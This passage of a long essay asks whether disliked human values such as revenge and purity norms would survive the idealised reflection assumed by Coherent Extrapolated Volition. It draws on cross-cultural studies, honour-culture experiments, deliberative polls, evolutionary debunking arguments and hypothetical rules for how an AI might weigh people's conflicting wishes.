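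Ozy later returned to the question in *On The Convergence of Human Ethics At Reflective Equilibrium*, which compares Ozy with Richard Hanania, a political commentator who had written that he cared more about pronouns than about genocide. Ozy imagines aliens kidnapping them both and making them study until their beliefs are complete and consistent. Ozy can't believe that this would leave anyone morally outraged by blue hair, but also finds it presumptuous to tell an articulate man that he doesn't know his own values. Hanania expected Ozy to change instead. He replied in the comments that on full reflection few people would want blue hair, because people want to attract mates.

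Ozy's version of the process also includes perfect empathy with everyone else, which would probably make anyone less hostile to strangers with blue hair. Hanania might have chosen a version with less empathy.

### When small differences grow

Two people may agree about every case they have met and still want very different things from a powerful AI. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If an AI pushes the whole future towards a slightly wrong goal, the result may be almost worthless, because two goals that recommend the same things in ordinary life can recommend very different things at the extremes. Carlsmith asks why this should be a problem only between humans and AIs. Some of his friends would be content with a future of blissful experiences cut off from reality, but Yudkowsky thinks such a future would lose nearly everything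 of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most things with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

People who seem to share a disliked value could disagree in the same way, and might not find out until they face a new situation. Two judges might both think murderers should suffer in proportion to their crimes, and never disagree about a sentence. But if they could bring the dead back to life, one might want to revive every tyrant in history for punishment, while the other might be appalled and think that no further punishment is due after death.

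Carlsmith calls the claim that people would come to agree if they reflected a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". But the argument that they would end up far apart also relies on an empirical assumption, as a simple model shows. Suppose two people rate a million possible futures, each person's ratings follow a bell curve, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.9. The first person's favourite will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on her own scale. Its expected rating on the second person's scale is about 0.9 × 4.9, or 4.4, which is better than all but a handful of the million. So searching harder for the best future would make one person's paradise worthless to the other only if the correlation weakened in the extreme cases.

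Agreement may well weaken in those cases, since nobody has ever had to form a view about most of them. Defenders of convergence expect agreement to hold up fairly well. They argue that human brains are very similar, and that people have already reached a lot of moral agreement in cities and states quite unlike the places where their ancestors evolved. They also argue that most people's wants are mainly about their own lives, so in a large and rich future people could live differently without getting in each other's way, and could trade where their wants still conflict.

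That last reason works for a preference for vanilla over chocolate, but not for revenge. Tomas's wish is about what happens to the neighbour, so no amount of land or wealth lets both of them have what they want. Many purity norms are similar, because those who hold them object to what strangers do in private. Carlsmith still thinks many humans would make a far better future than a paperclip machine would, and that we should worry less about whether anyone's values would be safe with absolute power and more about preventing anyone from having it.

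### What sixty societies agree on

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for agreement among existing societies. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and used game theory to identify seven types of behaviour that solve such problems: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. They then searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for passages on whether people thought each behaviour good or bad.

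The descriptions were favourable in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from the Micronesian islands of Chuuk, where stealing openly from someone could be admirable. *Universals of Morality (without God)* (Godfrey, 2024) quotes Whitehouse's explanation that such a theft shows dominance and courage, so bravery had taken priority over property. That may be right, but if one of the seven rules can always excuse a breach of another, very little evidence could count against the theory.

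Curry told Quartz, in *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". That code includes revenge, which Curry and colleagues list as part of reciprocity, along with trust, gratitude and making amends. They cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and in which 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a victim's relatives legitimate and 38 considered it a moral duty. If convergence means keeping whatever most societies already share, there is a reasonable case that revenge would survive.

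Purity isn't on the list because the theory doesn't include it. The researchers looked for seven things, and finding them doesn't show that nothing else is universal. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of the field, criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. Evidence coded from old ethnographies also has other problems. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods across 15 cultures, mentions missing data, unrepresentative choices of society and outdated categories.

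Even perfect agreement on the seven rules would leave most moral disputes open, because people can agree on a broad value without agreeing on what it requires. A broad value can leave open:

- whom it covers. Tomas's uncles and a city lawyer both believe in helping their own group, but the uncles mean the family and the lawyer means the nation.
- what counts as honouring it. Both think that a killing calls for an answer. To the uncles, a prison sentence is no answer at all.
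- what happens when it conflicts with another value. Tomas's grandfather valued loyalty to his dead as much as anyone, and valued peace more.

The study mostly measured whether people think a behaviour is good, and hardly addressed these questions. People do agree on some particulars. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' paper describes a survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found that people generally agreed on how much various offences should be tolerated and how severely the authorities should punish them. But they were rating official punishment, and Tomas's uncles would rather not involve officials.

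### Insults and generous players

Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen examine one of these disagreements in *Culture of Honor* (1996). They argue that white men in the American South are more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult or a threat, though not of violence in general. They trace this to settlers from herding regions, where thieves could steal a family's whole wealth in a night and the law was far away, so a herder's safety depended on a reputation for retaliating.

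Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested male students from the northern and southern United States at the University of Michigan. A man bumped into some of them and called them an obscene name. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners, compared with 33% in insulted northerners and about 40% in students who weren't insulted. In another experiment, a very large man walked towards each student down a corridor too narrow for both. Southerners who hadn't been insulted stepped aside when he was about 2.7 metres away, but insulted southerners waited until he was 0.9 metres away. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside.

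Cohen and Nisbett also wrote to employers around the country, posing as a job applicant who had killed a man. The man had slept with the applicant's fiancée, boasted about it in a bar and challenged him to a fight. Southern and western employers sent warmer replies than northern ones. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, the replies did not differ by region.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used this work against moral realism in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). A realist can blame a moral disagreement on false beliefs, self-interest or poor reasoning, any of which extrapolation might correct. Doris and Plakias found no plausible explanation of this kind for the employers' disagreement. The employers had all read the same letter, had nothing to gain, and showed no sign of reasoning badly. Doris and Plakias cautiously concluded that the disagreement would probably survive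 ideal conditions.

They may have ruled out false beliefs too quickly. A southern employer might think that a man who lets such an insult pass will suffer worse ones, which could be true in his town and false in Boston. Vandello, Cohen and Ransom reported in 2008 that southern men were more likely than northerners to overestimate how aggressive their peers were. If men fight because they think their peers would despise them for not fighting, telling them all the truth might stop many of the fights. It wouldn't affect a man who fights because he would otherwise despise himself. We can't tell from the experiments which motive the insulted students had, because they all had an audience or at least an enemy who would remember.

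*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, reports an experiment in which 1,120 students in 16 cities played a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put them into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned the most by contributing nothing. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could pay one token to have three taken away from another member.

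Players in every city punished people who gave little. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, players also spent heavily on punishing people who had given as much as the punisher or more, which players in Boston and Melbourne rarely did. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens.

Some of this was probably revenge. Players who had lost tokens for being stingy couldn't see who had punished them, and may have guessed that the generous players had done it. Others may have resented people who made them look bad. Either way, players in all 16 cities were returning an injury, as reciprocity requires, but they disagreed about what counts as one. Antisocial punishment was more common where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging and had less confidence in the rule of law. So it may be a habit people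 learn where they can't rely on strangers, and it might fade if strangers became more reliable. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation*, a cross-cultural study, found that cooperative societies also tend to respond to wrongdoers with gossip rather than physical confrontation.

### Forty years of surveys

*Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, used surveys of 76 countries and found that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. Over the same period, people around the world gained more schooling and much more access to each other's opinions, which should have brought values closer together if knowledge tends to produce agreement. Values about tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality can be justified, diverged the most, mainly because rich Western countries changed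 faster than the rest or in a different direction. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

This is evidence against the idea that ordinary modern life brings agreement, but it is a weak test of extrapolation. Countries didn't all receive the same information, and some governments worked hard to prevent that. Non-Western countries may also be following the West with a delay, in which case a gap that widened for forty years could still close. The regional pattern fits the idea that people who have more to do with each other come to agree, but it fits equally well with neighbours copying each other's mistakes.

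Over longer periods, societies have come to agree on some questions. Nearly every society of any size once accepted slavery, and no state now permits it by law. Sixteen countries had abolished the death penalty by 1977, according to Amnesty International, compared with more than a hundred today. But laws can converge without a matching change in values. Britain stopped hanging murderers in 1965, although most of the public wanted to keep the penalty, and support didn't fall below half in the British Social Attitudes survey until 2014. Over that time, people who remembered hangings were dying and younger people were taking their place, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from people changing their minds.

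### Growing up together for a weekend

Nobody can directly test what people would want if they had grown up farther together, but the deliberative polls that political scientist James Fishkin has organised since the 1990s are something like a brief version of that process. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, spends a weekend discussing it in small groups with moderators, questions experts from opposing sides, and answers the survey again.

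The first national deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, was about crime. Beforehand, 57% of the roughly 300 participants thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime, and afterwards 38% did. Most still favoured the death penalty for some crimes. We would expect this if deliberation corrected beliefs about what punishment achieves but mostly didn't change people's wish to see offenders get the punishment they deserve. However, one weekend may be too short to change a deeper conviction.

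For a larger poll, 523 American voters met in Dallas in 2019 to discuss the issues that divided the parties most. As with foreign aid, opponents turned out to disagree less than their slogans suggested. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Views changed much less in a control group that stayed at home.

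But most of these questions were about policies, and someone can drop a policy because it costs too much without changing what they value. Christian List, Fishkin and two colleagues (2013) compared many deliberative polls and found that people became more likely to agree on what the disagreement was about, for example by arranging the options along the same line from one extreme to the other, but usually didn't reach a consensus. Two people can agree that the question is how much suffering a murderer deserves and give opposite answers. The setting also matters, because moderators keep everyone polite and make sure that quiet people speak. The weekend therefore includes some of the "niceness" that Yudkowsky wanted people to get from growing up together.

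In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked a representative sample of 500 Americans more directly about values. They gave participants difficult requests that someone might send to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about how the chatbot should respond, kept asking what they would pay attention to in such a situation, and wrote the answer on a card as a value. Participants then read short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", with arrows leading from values to those judged wiser.

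About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had looked for advice about abortion, often rose towards the top even though nobody had labelled these people experts. This is some of the best evidence that people who disagree politically can recognise the same change as an improvement, which is roughly what convergence requires.

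The interview may have produced some of the agreement. The researchers wanted to get past slogans and rules that people had absorbed from others and identify what each person found meaningful to attend to. A participant who began by saying that abortion is always forbidden would have to answer further questions until something else appeared on the card. This helps someone like Bob, who would give up his rule if he understood himself better, but if a participant values the rule itself, the card leaves out the value in dispute. A language model also wrote the stories, and it is easy to tell a story so that the character seems to grow. Participants never saw the best story a defender of the rule could write about someone moving the other way.

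People can also think a process is fair without agreeing with its result, and most of the cards were broad. Nearly everyone might agree that it is wise to help the girl explore what her faith means to her, but a priest and a clinic counsellor could both sincerely follow that card and give her opposite advice.

Later projects have mostly tried to improve the methods rather than test for deeper agreement. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement for them all to endorse. British participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards. But vague statements are easier for everyone to accept, so such a system may favor them. Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others proposed in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that both institutions and AI systems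 should use richer descriptions of values than votes or preferences provide.

A test of revenge would need people who disagree about it. Researchers could build a moral graph with families from a district like Tomas's and families from a city, let both sides write the stories, and then ask about a particular killing. Both sides might judge that a man becomes wiser when he stops thinking of his own pride and starts thinking of what he owes the dead. That agreement would not settle whether he owes them the neighbour's life.

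## Applying the same tests to well-liked values

In an online debate about CEV in 2012, a supporter of the proposal predicted that religious intolerance and bigotry wouldn't survive extrapolation, because they rest on false beliefs, inconsistent ideas and fear. A sceptic noticed that in every example, other people's values moved towards the supporter's. The sceptic asked whether the supporter expected as many of their own important values to be contradicted, and which ones.

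The supporter expected to lose many values, though fewer than intolerant people would. When asked to name them, they compared the request to asking someone which of their beliefs are false. They listed some questions they were unsure about, such as whether monogamy is best and whether duplicating a person matters morally, but they were quite certain that existing lives have high value. So they didn't name any conviction that it would hurt to give up.

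A person can be confident in each of their values and still expect to lose some. Someone who holds 20 important values and gives each a 90% chance of surviving should expect to lose two. If the chances are independent, the chance of keeping all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To have a 90% chance of keeping them all, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each one.

Sometimes we have good reason to expect other people to change their views more than we will. An astronomer expects astrologers to give up more beliefs than she will, and she can point to failed predictions that they could check for themselves. To justify the same expectation about values, we would need to point to a mistake that people can identify without relying on the value in dispute. If people say widows shouldn't eat fish because it excites sexual desire, someone with no opinion about widows could find out whether it does.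 But someone who expects people to give up revenge because it is cruel is only restating the disagreement.

The sceptic also noticed that the supporter would rather extrapolate the values of a small team of trusted programmers than those of all humanity. If everyone's values converged, it wouldn't matter whom the AI started with. The supporter answered that an ideal procedure would reach the same values from either group, but the first version might not be ideal, and a flawed version that started with religious extremists could do terrible things before anyone improved it. Starting with the small team is a sensible precaution against a faulty procedure, but someone who would still prefer that team if the procedure were perfect doesn't expect everyone's values to converge.

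### Where a value came from

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a moral belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, breaks such arguments into two premises. The first is that some process explains why a person holds the belief, and the second is that this process doesn't track the truth. If you chose a belief by tossing a coin, you would have no justification for it once you remembered doing so. However, a causal explanation undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for good reasons. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

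The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene, who is also a psychologist, have used such arguments against some moral intuitions but not others. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the five. Greene suggested that our ancestors evolved a strong reaction against violence at close quarters but none to switches and levers, which are too recent. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer asked why it should matter morally that someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago. Both concluded that we should rely less on these intuitions and more on consequences.

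In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene applied the argument to retribution and taboo. He cited the research on what drives the punishments people choose and on how they judge harmless acts, such as cleaning a bathroom with a flag. He argued that anger and disgust produce these judgements, and that philosophers then invent principles to fit them. If he is right, people who understood their own minds would give up desert and purity but keep their concern for welfare, as the selectivity claim predicts.

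Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the science contributes very little to this argument. Even if emotion causes a judgement, we need a further reason to think that the emotion is misleading. In what he thought was the best version of the argument, the intuition about pushing responds to something morally irrelevant, namely how close the killer is to the victim. But we need a moral intuition to judge that closeness is irrelevant, and we could have had it without any brain scans. Similarly, if someone tells Tomas that his anger merely responds to what the neighbour did, they have already assumed that the past doesn't matter.

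Kahane has a different worry, that the argument undermines more values than Greene and Singer intend. Greene asks whether we can comfortably ignore starving children far away if we do so only because our ancestors never met anyone from so far away. We could become consistent by helping all children or by helping none. Evolution also explains why we want to help children at all, so it gives us no reason to prefer helping all of them.

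Singer thinks equal concern for everyone avoids the problem, because natural selection wouldn't favour it. Kahane draws an analogy with a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Likewise, if we should distrust our evolved concern for relatives, we should also distrust the concern for strangers that we reach by extending it.

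Sharon Street, who defended the coherent Caligula, had already taken the argument further in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People who think some things are valuable regardless of what anyone cares about could say that natural selection led our ancestors towards truths about value. But biologists can explain our ancestors' values without such truths, since creatures that valued their own survival left more descendants. Or they could say that selection had nothing to do with the truth, in which case it would be remarkable luck if our values were right. Darwin thought that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street concluded that value depends on what we care about, not that nothing matters.

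If she is right, debunking no longer works against revenge or kindness. Kahane points out that these arguments assume there is an independent truth about value that evolution could have led us to miss. CEV starts from what people care about, so its defenders can't dismiss revenge just by saying that it evolved. The argument might still persuade Tomas if he thinks revenge is a duty that holds regardless of what anyone wants, or if he would be ashamed to learn that his desire for revenge serves his genes. But it would then depend on his other beliefs or desires, and an avenger who doesn't share them might be unmoved.

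Kahane considers limiting the damage by reducing our confidence in each value in proportion to evolution's influence on it, since values differ a great deal between cultures and evolution can't explain all of them equally well. But he expects even this to change our moral outlook radically, and he doubts that it would leave us with utilitarianism.

### A drift that has lasted for centuries

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, offers a reason to think that the well-liked values are different. He defines liberalism as treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He argues that societies have been moving towards these values for centuries, and that the best explanation is that the values are correct.

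His evidence includes the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval courts could execute people for stealing cabbages, and Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves. Since then, slavery has become illegal, torture is no longer an accepted part of criminal investigations, women have gained the vote and empires have broken up.

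Huemer thinks evolution can't explain the long shift toward liberal values. If these values helped people to reproduce, we would expect them to have appeared long before recorded history. If they didn't help, evolution may explain the older, harsher values, but a liberal can accept that. If they began to help only recently, attitudes have changed far too fast for evolution to be the cause. Racists, for example, didn't suddenly start having fewer children in the 1960s. Culture can change faster, but Huemer doubts that attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women would have moved in the same direction for so long by chance.

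He suggests that in every generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors. They also tend to be intelligent and influential, so they shift everyone else's views a little. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Later reformers, who had grown up with that tolerance, found it easier to extend it further.

This process would be a real-life extrapolation, but eugenics spread in much the same way. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes a similar objection to Michael Smith, who was hopeful because argument had settled old disputes. Societies may come to agree because of things unrelated to good reasons, such as conquest or imitation, so a realist has to show separately that they agreed for good reasons.

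Others think they can explain the trend without moral truths. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) argues that the history fits antirealism better. The book *Moral Teleology* accepts that there has been moral progress but attributes it to cultural evolution. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, attributes most of the change to rising wealth, which alters people's values in predictable ways. Huemer doubts such explanations because the aristocrats of the past were rich, secure and thoroughly illiberal. A possible answer from the post is that rich societies can differ from poor ones in ways that rich individuals don't differ from their poorer neighbours. For example, rich societies have much lower birth rates, even where rich people have about as many children as everyone else.

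The post adds that opinions can change without converging, and that they may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago. Jackson and Medvedev's finding that countries have moved apart on tolerance is consistent with this doubt. Huemer also wrote that democracy looked ready to take over the globe. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, has since counted slightly more autocracies than democracies, though a couple of decades of setbacks can't refute a claim about centuries.

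*Ethics is not geometry*, an online essay from 2010, uses the history of changing values to criticize people who want to build an AI around human values. It argues that tolerance and empathy have changed more than any other values, so they are the least constant part of what humans care about. Homer's audience admired skill at violence, so if we want to preserve what humans have always valued, we have more reason to preserve violence than gentleness. And someone who prefers gentleness because history has revealed it to be true is looking for moral truth, and doesn't need to consult human values.

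Even if Huemer is right, the trend he describes is mainly a reason to expect that people would stop forcing values like revenge and purity on others and stop enforcing them cruelly. It doesn't show whether people would give up the values themselves. A retributivist can be a liberal in Huemer's sense, because punishing a murderer may not be gratuitous, and so can a woman who keeps her religion's food laws and never criticises what others eat.

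### Tomas's sons

Most critics of revenge approve of parents who put their own children first. Suppose that during a fire Tomas can save either his son or two children he has never met, and he saves his son.

Parents may favor their own children partly because doing so helps the children. Parents know their own children best, and children do well when particular adults are responsible for them. But suppose a public nursery raised every child perfectly, so that nobody gained from a parent's special devotion. Most parents would still want to do more for their own child than for others, so they probably value doing so for its own sake.

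False beliefs don't seem to explain much of parental love either. If a hospital told Tomas that it had given him the wrong baby ten years ago, he would be shaken, but he would probably go on loving the boy he had raised. He might also start to worry about his biological child. His love for the boy doesn't depend on believing that they share genes, even though parental love evolved because it helped genes to spread.

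That evolutionary explanation is about as strong as any we have for a human value. If an evolved origin were enough to discredit revenge, it should also discredit love of one's own children. Huemer accepts something close to this. He lists two ideas as apparent evolutionary biases: that one's own offspring are more important than other people, and that it is good to kill others for their land.

But that idea can mean two things. Tomas may think that his son matters more than other children from everyone's point of view, so strangers should also save his son first. He would probably give this up once he noticed that the neighbour thinks the same about his own son, with equal reason. Or he may think that every father, including the neighbour, should put his own children first. He could consistently hold this view while believing that all children are equally valuable.

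So the modest version would probably survive most kinds of extrapolation. It is less likely to survive procedures that build in impartiality, such as perfect empathy with everyone. A father who felt two strangers' terror as vividly as his son's might save the strangers. Using such a procedure to get rid of revenge would probably weaken parental love too, because Tomas wants revenge partly out of the same attachment to his family.

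### Equal worth

The belief that all people have equal moral worth is more vulnerable to new information. Some people hold it because they think God made everyone in his image. In *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that Locke's belief in equality rested on his Christianity, and doubted whether secular arguments could easily replace that religious basis. The argument that critics of Goetz made about gay marriage implies that some egalitarians would lose their reason for believing in equality if they learned that there was no god.

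Secular egalitarians usually base people's equal worth on a shared ability, such as the ability to reason or to have a sense of justice. But people have these abilities to different degrees. Rawls proposed that everyone above a certain minimum counts equally, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. Someone who thought about this for a long time might ask why differences above the minimum don't matter if the ability is what gives people their worth. They might answer that worth never depended on ability, but then their belief in equal worth has no further justification, much like the retributivist's belief in desert.

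Huemer thinks that equality doesn't look like an evolved bias, since valuing it means no longer favouring one's own group. But in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people evolved to resent domination, and that hunter-gatherers band together against anyone who tries to rule them. Nietzsche argued that the weak invented such ideals out of resentment towards the strong. An opponent could use either account to debunk equality about as easily as Greene debunked retribution, though neither shows that equality is a mistake.

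We could test whether someone values equality for its own sake by promising them a secure place at the top of a peaceful caste society. If they lost interest in equality, they had wanted it for protection. If they still objected on behalf of people at the bottom who were content, they probably valued equality for its own sake.

The two values can also threaten each other. Children with devoted parents get advantages that other children don't. Rawls asked whether equal opportunity would therefore require abolishing the family, and conceded that the idea, taken by itself, tends to support doing so. He thought other principles of justice made abolition less urgent. But a person who had to make all their values consistent might give up some equality to protect the family, or weaken the family to protect equality. Most people who approve of both would be sorry to see either reduced.

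### Purity without religion

Some critics say that secular liberals have purity norms of their own but describe them as concerns about harm. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt pointed to shops that sell products to cleanse the body of "toxins" and to some of the moral passion in environmentalism. Others argue that liberals treat sexual autonomy as sacred, because they weigh costs and benefits when they regulate business or smoking but stop doing so when the subject is sex.

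The obvious test is to look for a harmless act that liberals condemn or a harmful one that they defend. In one online argument, a critic who made the charge about sex gave few specific examples, saying they would cause too much outrage. His opponent replied that liberals tolerate homosexuality because it hurts nobody, and condemn rape and lying about infections because those hurt people.

Researchers have found better examples. Frimer, Tell and Haidt (2015), in *Liberals Condemn Sacrilege Too*, asked people about a climber who had drilled bolts into Cerro Torre, a mountain in Patagonia. Liberals condemned him although he had hurt no one. In a 2016 survey of Americans by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 64% opposed genetically modified food, and about seven in ten of those opponents said it should be banned no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. Opponents in the United States aren't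 especially liberal. They usually talk about safety, but the survey suggests that proof of safety wouldn't satisfy many of them.

Equality can have a similar effect. In experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, people set insurance premiums for different neighbourhoods. Committed racial egalitarians refused to use accurate accident or fire statistics once they learned that the riskier areas were mostly black. Those who had already used the figures then tried to reaffirm that they were fair-minded, much as someone might wash after touching something unclean. They may still have been objecting to unfairness, because it seems unfair to charge a careful driver more for the neighbours' accidents. But people can evidently protect a value that critics admire in much the same way as the temple priest protects his vessels.

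If a liberal cares only about harm, they should drop the objection once they learn that the mountain felt nothing and no climber minded. Someone who still thought the bolts had defiled the mountain would be in the same position as the cousin who still condemned Julie and Mark after reading their diaries.

### People who expect to dislike the result

In 2008, a commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays guessed that he would be horrified by the results of CEV even though most people would be happy with them. Another commenter suggested that this was because children can pick up a wide variety of basic moral concerns, and growing up with science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism might have given Yudkowsky unusual terminal values. Yudkowsky had expected some horror at first sight, but the first commenter's guess allows for a worse possibility, that he would fully understand the result and still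 hate it.

Some utilitarians fear the same thing. In *CEV*, an essay subtitled "a utilitarian critique", Brian Tomasik says he would accept a reasonable extrapolation of his own values but not of humanity's. He cares far more about suffering, including that of wild animals, than about anything else. He objects to including both people who want sinners to burn forever and people who want to spread life through the universe or leave nature alone. Many readers will share his view of hell but admire the love of wilderness. Tomasik sees wilderness as full of animals that starve or get eaten, and he fears that humanity's extrapolated values would spread such places to other planets.

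He doesn't expect information to remove all these disagreements. Among nonreligious people who have thought hard about abortion, some still oppose it and others don't. He even considers that CEV might be worse than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips, because that might involve less suffering. One commenter replies that the wish to torture sinful children would disappear with slightly more intelligence and wisdom, and another asks how anyone could guarantee that.

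Tomasik directly answers the sceptic's 2012 question by naming one of his own values that he expects to lose. He later became more sympathetic to CEV as a compromise between people with different values, though he still felt apprehensive about its conclusions.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that most people want to correct their values. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), he worried that AI researchers imagine everyone is like moral philosophers, who suspect they are confused and are eager to resolve the confusion by reasoning. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he suggested that most people instead use moral displays to win respect from their group. He has since written that morality is "in large part a status game", and that people avoid admitting this because talking about status lowers their own.

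If Dai is right, the well-liked values are in as much danger as the disliked ones. Tomas's uncles win respect by praising avengers, while a professor in the city wins it by condemning them. Like the campaigner against green shoes, either might be embarrassed to read a printout of their motives. More intelligence might also just make people better at competing for respect. They could find subtler offences to condemn and better arguments for doing so, without asking whether the condemnation was right.

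But "status" can explain almost any moral opinion after the fact, as Dai's critics have complained. We could test the idea by looking at what people do when nobody will find out. Crockett's players paid to punish cheats who would never learn of it, and won no respect from the other players, although the experimenters could see their choices. A donor who gives anonymously to strangers passes the same test for kindness. If the professor learned that everyone she respected now admired avengers, but she still opposed revenge in private, her opposition would not depend on the status it brought her. The uncles could pass too, if they still believed in revenge after the whole district had come to despise it.

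## Deciding what to do with a disliked value that survives

Suppose Tomas has learned every relevant fact, heard every argument and thought for as long as anyone could ask, and he still wants his neighbour to suffer. Suppose too that some of the people who condemned Julie and Mark still want such couples punished. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes would need a rule for combining these wishes with everyone else's, and the proposed rules differ greatly in how they would treat Tomas.

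### Strength as well as numbers

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and strong disagreement doesn't cancel their agreement. Coherence rises as more people share a wish, and as they hold it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people object, though a muddled objection counts for less. Yudkowsky said this isn't a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

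He gave no formula, but an invented one shows how such a rule might work. It multiplies the percentage of people who hold a wish by the wish's strength, from 0 to 10, and by its clarity, from 0 (completely muddled) to 1. Suppose 60% of people mildly want murderers to suffer more than public safety requires, with a strength of 2 and a clarity of 0.5. Their wish scores 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60. If 10% of people firmly object, with a strength of 9 and a clarity of 1, their objection scores 10 × 9 × 1 = 90, so the AI doesn't add to the murderers' suffering.

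Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an action to be easier than winning support for one. Suppose the AI acts only when a wish scores at least three times as much as the objections to it. If the 60% cleared up their muddle, their score would rise to 120, still far below the 270 needed. But if the strength of their feeling also rose to 5 out of 10, they would score 300, and the AI would make murderers suffer.

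Under the rule, it doesn't matter whether a wish is kind. Avengers often feel very strongly, while people in a distant city may disapprove of feuds without giving them much thought. The avengers could be the 10% with the strong preference, and their critics the 60% with the weak one. The avengers would outscore their critics 90 to 60, and the AI would refuse to help them only because they need 180.

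An AI's refusal to help Tomas may not be enough to protect his neighbour. If the critics ask the AI to protect the neighbour, their wish scores 60 and the avengers' objection scores 90, so the AI does nothing and Tomas shoots the neighbour. Arbital gives pizza toppings as an example of something an AI should leave alone when people's wishes don't cohere. Leaving toppings alone does no harm, because people can choose their own. But when people disagree about whether to protect an unpopular minority, leaving things alone favours whichever side is already stronger, so the minority will probably be safe if it has good police and powerful friends, but not if it is persecuted.

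Yudkowsky's paper suggests a partial answer: preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify making people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Suppose the AI will prevent something if the wish to prevent it scores at least half as much as the objections. The critics then need a score of only 45 to save the neighbour, and they have 60.

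But purity norms are mostly wishes to prevent things. Suppose 30% of people want to stop adult siblings from having sex, with a strength of 3 and perfect clarity, for a score of 90. Very few siblings want to have sex, so their objections add little to the opposing score. If another 20% of people defend the siblings' freedom with a strength of 4, they score 80, and the purists need only 40 for the AI to side with them. So a rule that makes prevention easy would protect people from those who want revenge, but it would also let others stop what they do in private.

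Yudkowsky soon began to treat these rules as provisional. He decided that he had confused two questions, how to make a future nice to live in and how to find out what kind of future people want. CEV was meant to answer the second, and he now thought that rules about coherence belonged mainly to the first. He worried that people who have to compromise on everything can almost never agree to get rid of compromise, so he thought that people who agreed strongly enough might need the power to rewrite the whole system. That power would make the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but a large enough majority of retributivists could also use it to take away the minority's power to block them.

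### A parliament with a few fanatics

Another way to combine conflicting wishes comes from Bostrom's 2009 proposal for how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, with more delegates for the theories you find more probable, and the delegates bargain and vote. Arbital applies the idea to CEV by giving each person a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes.

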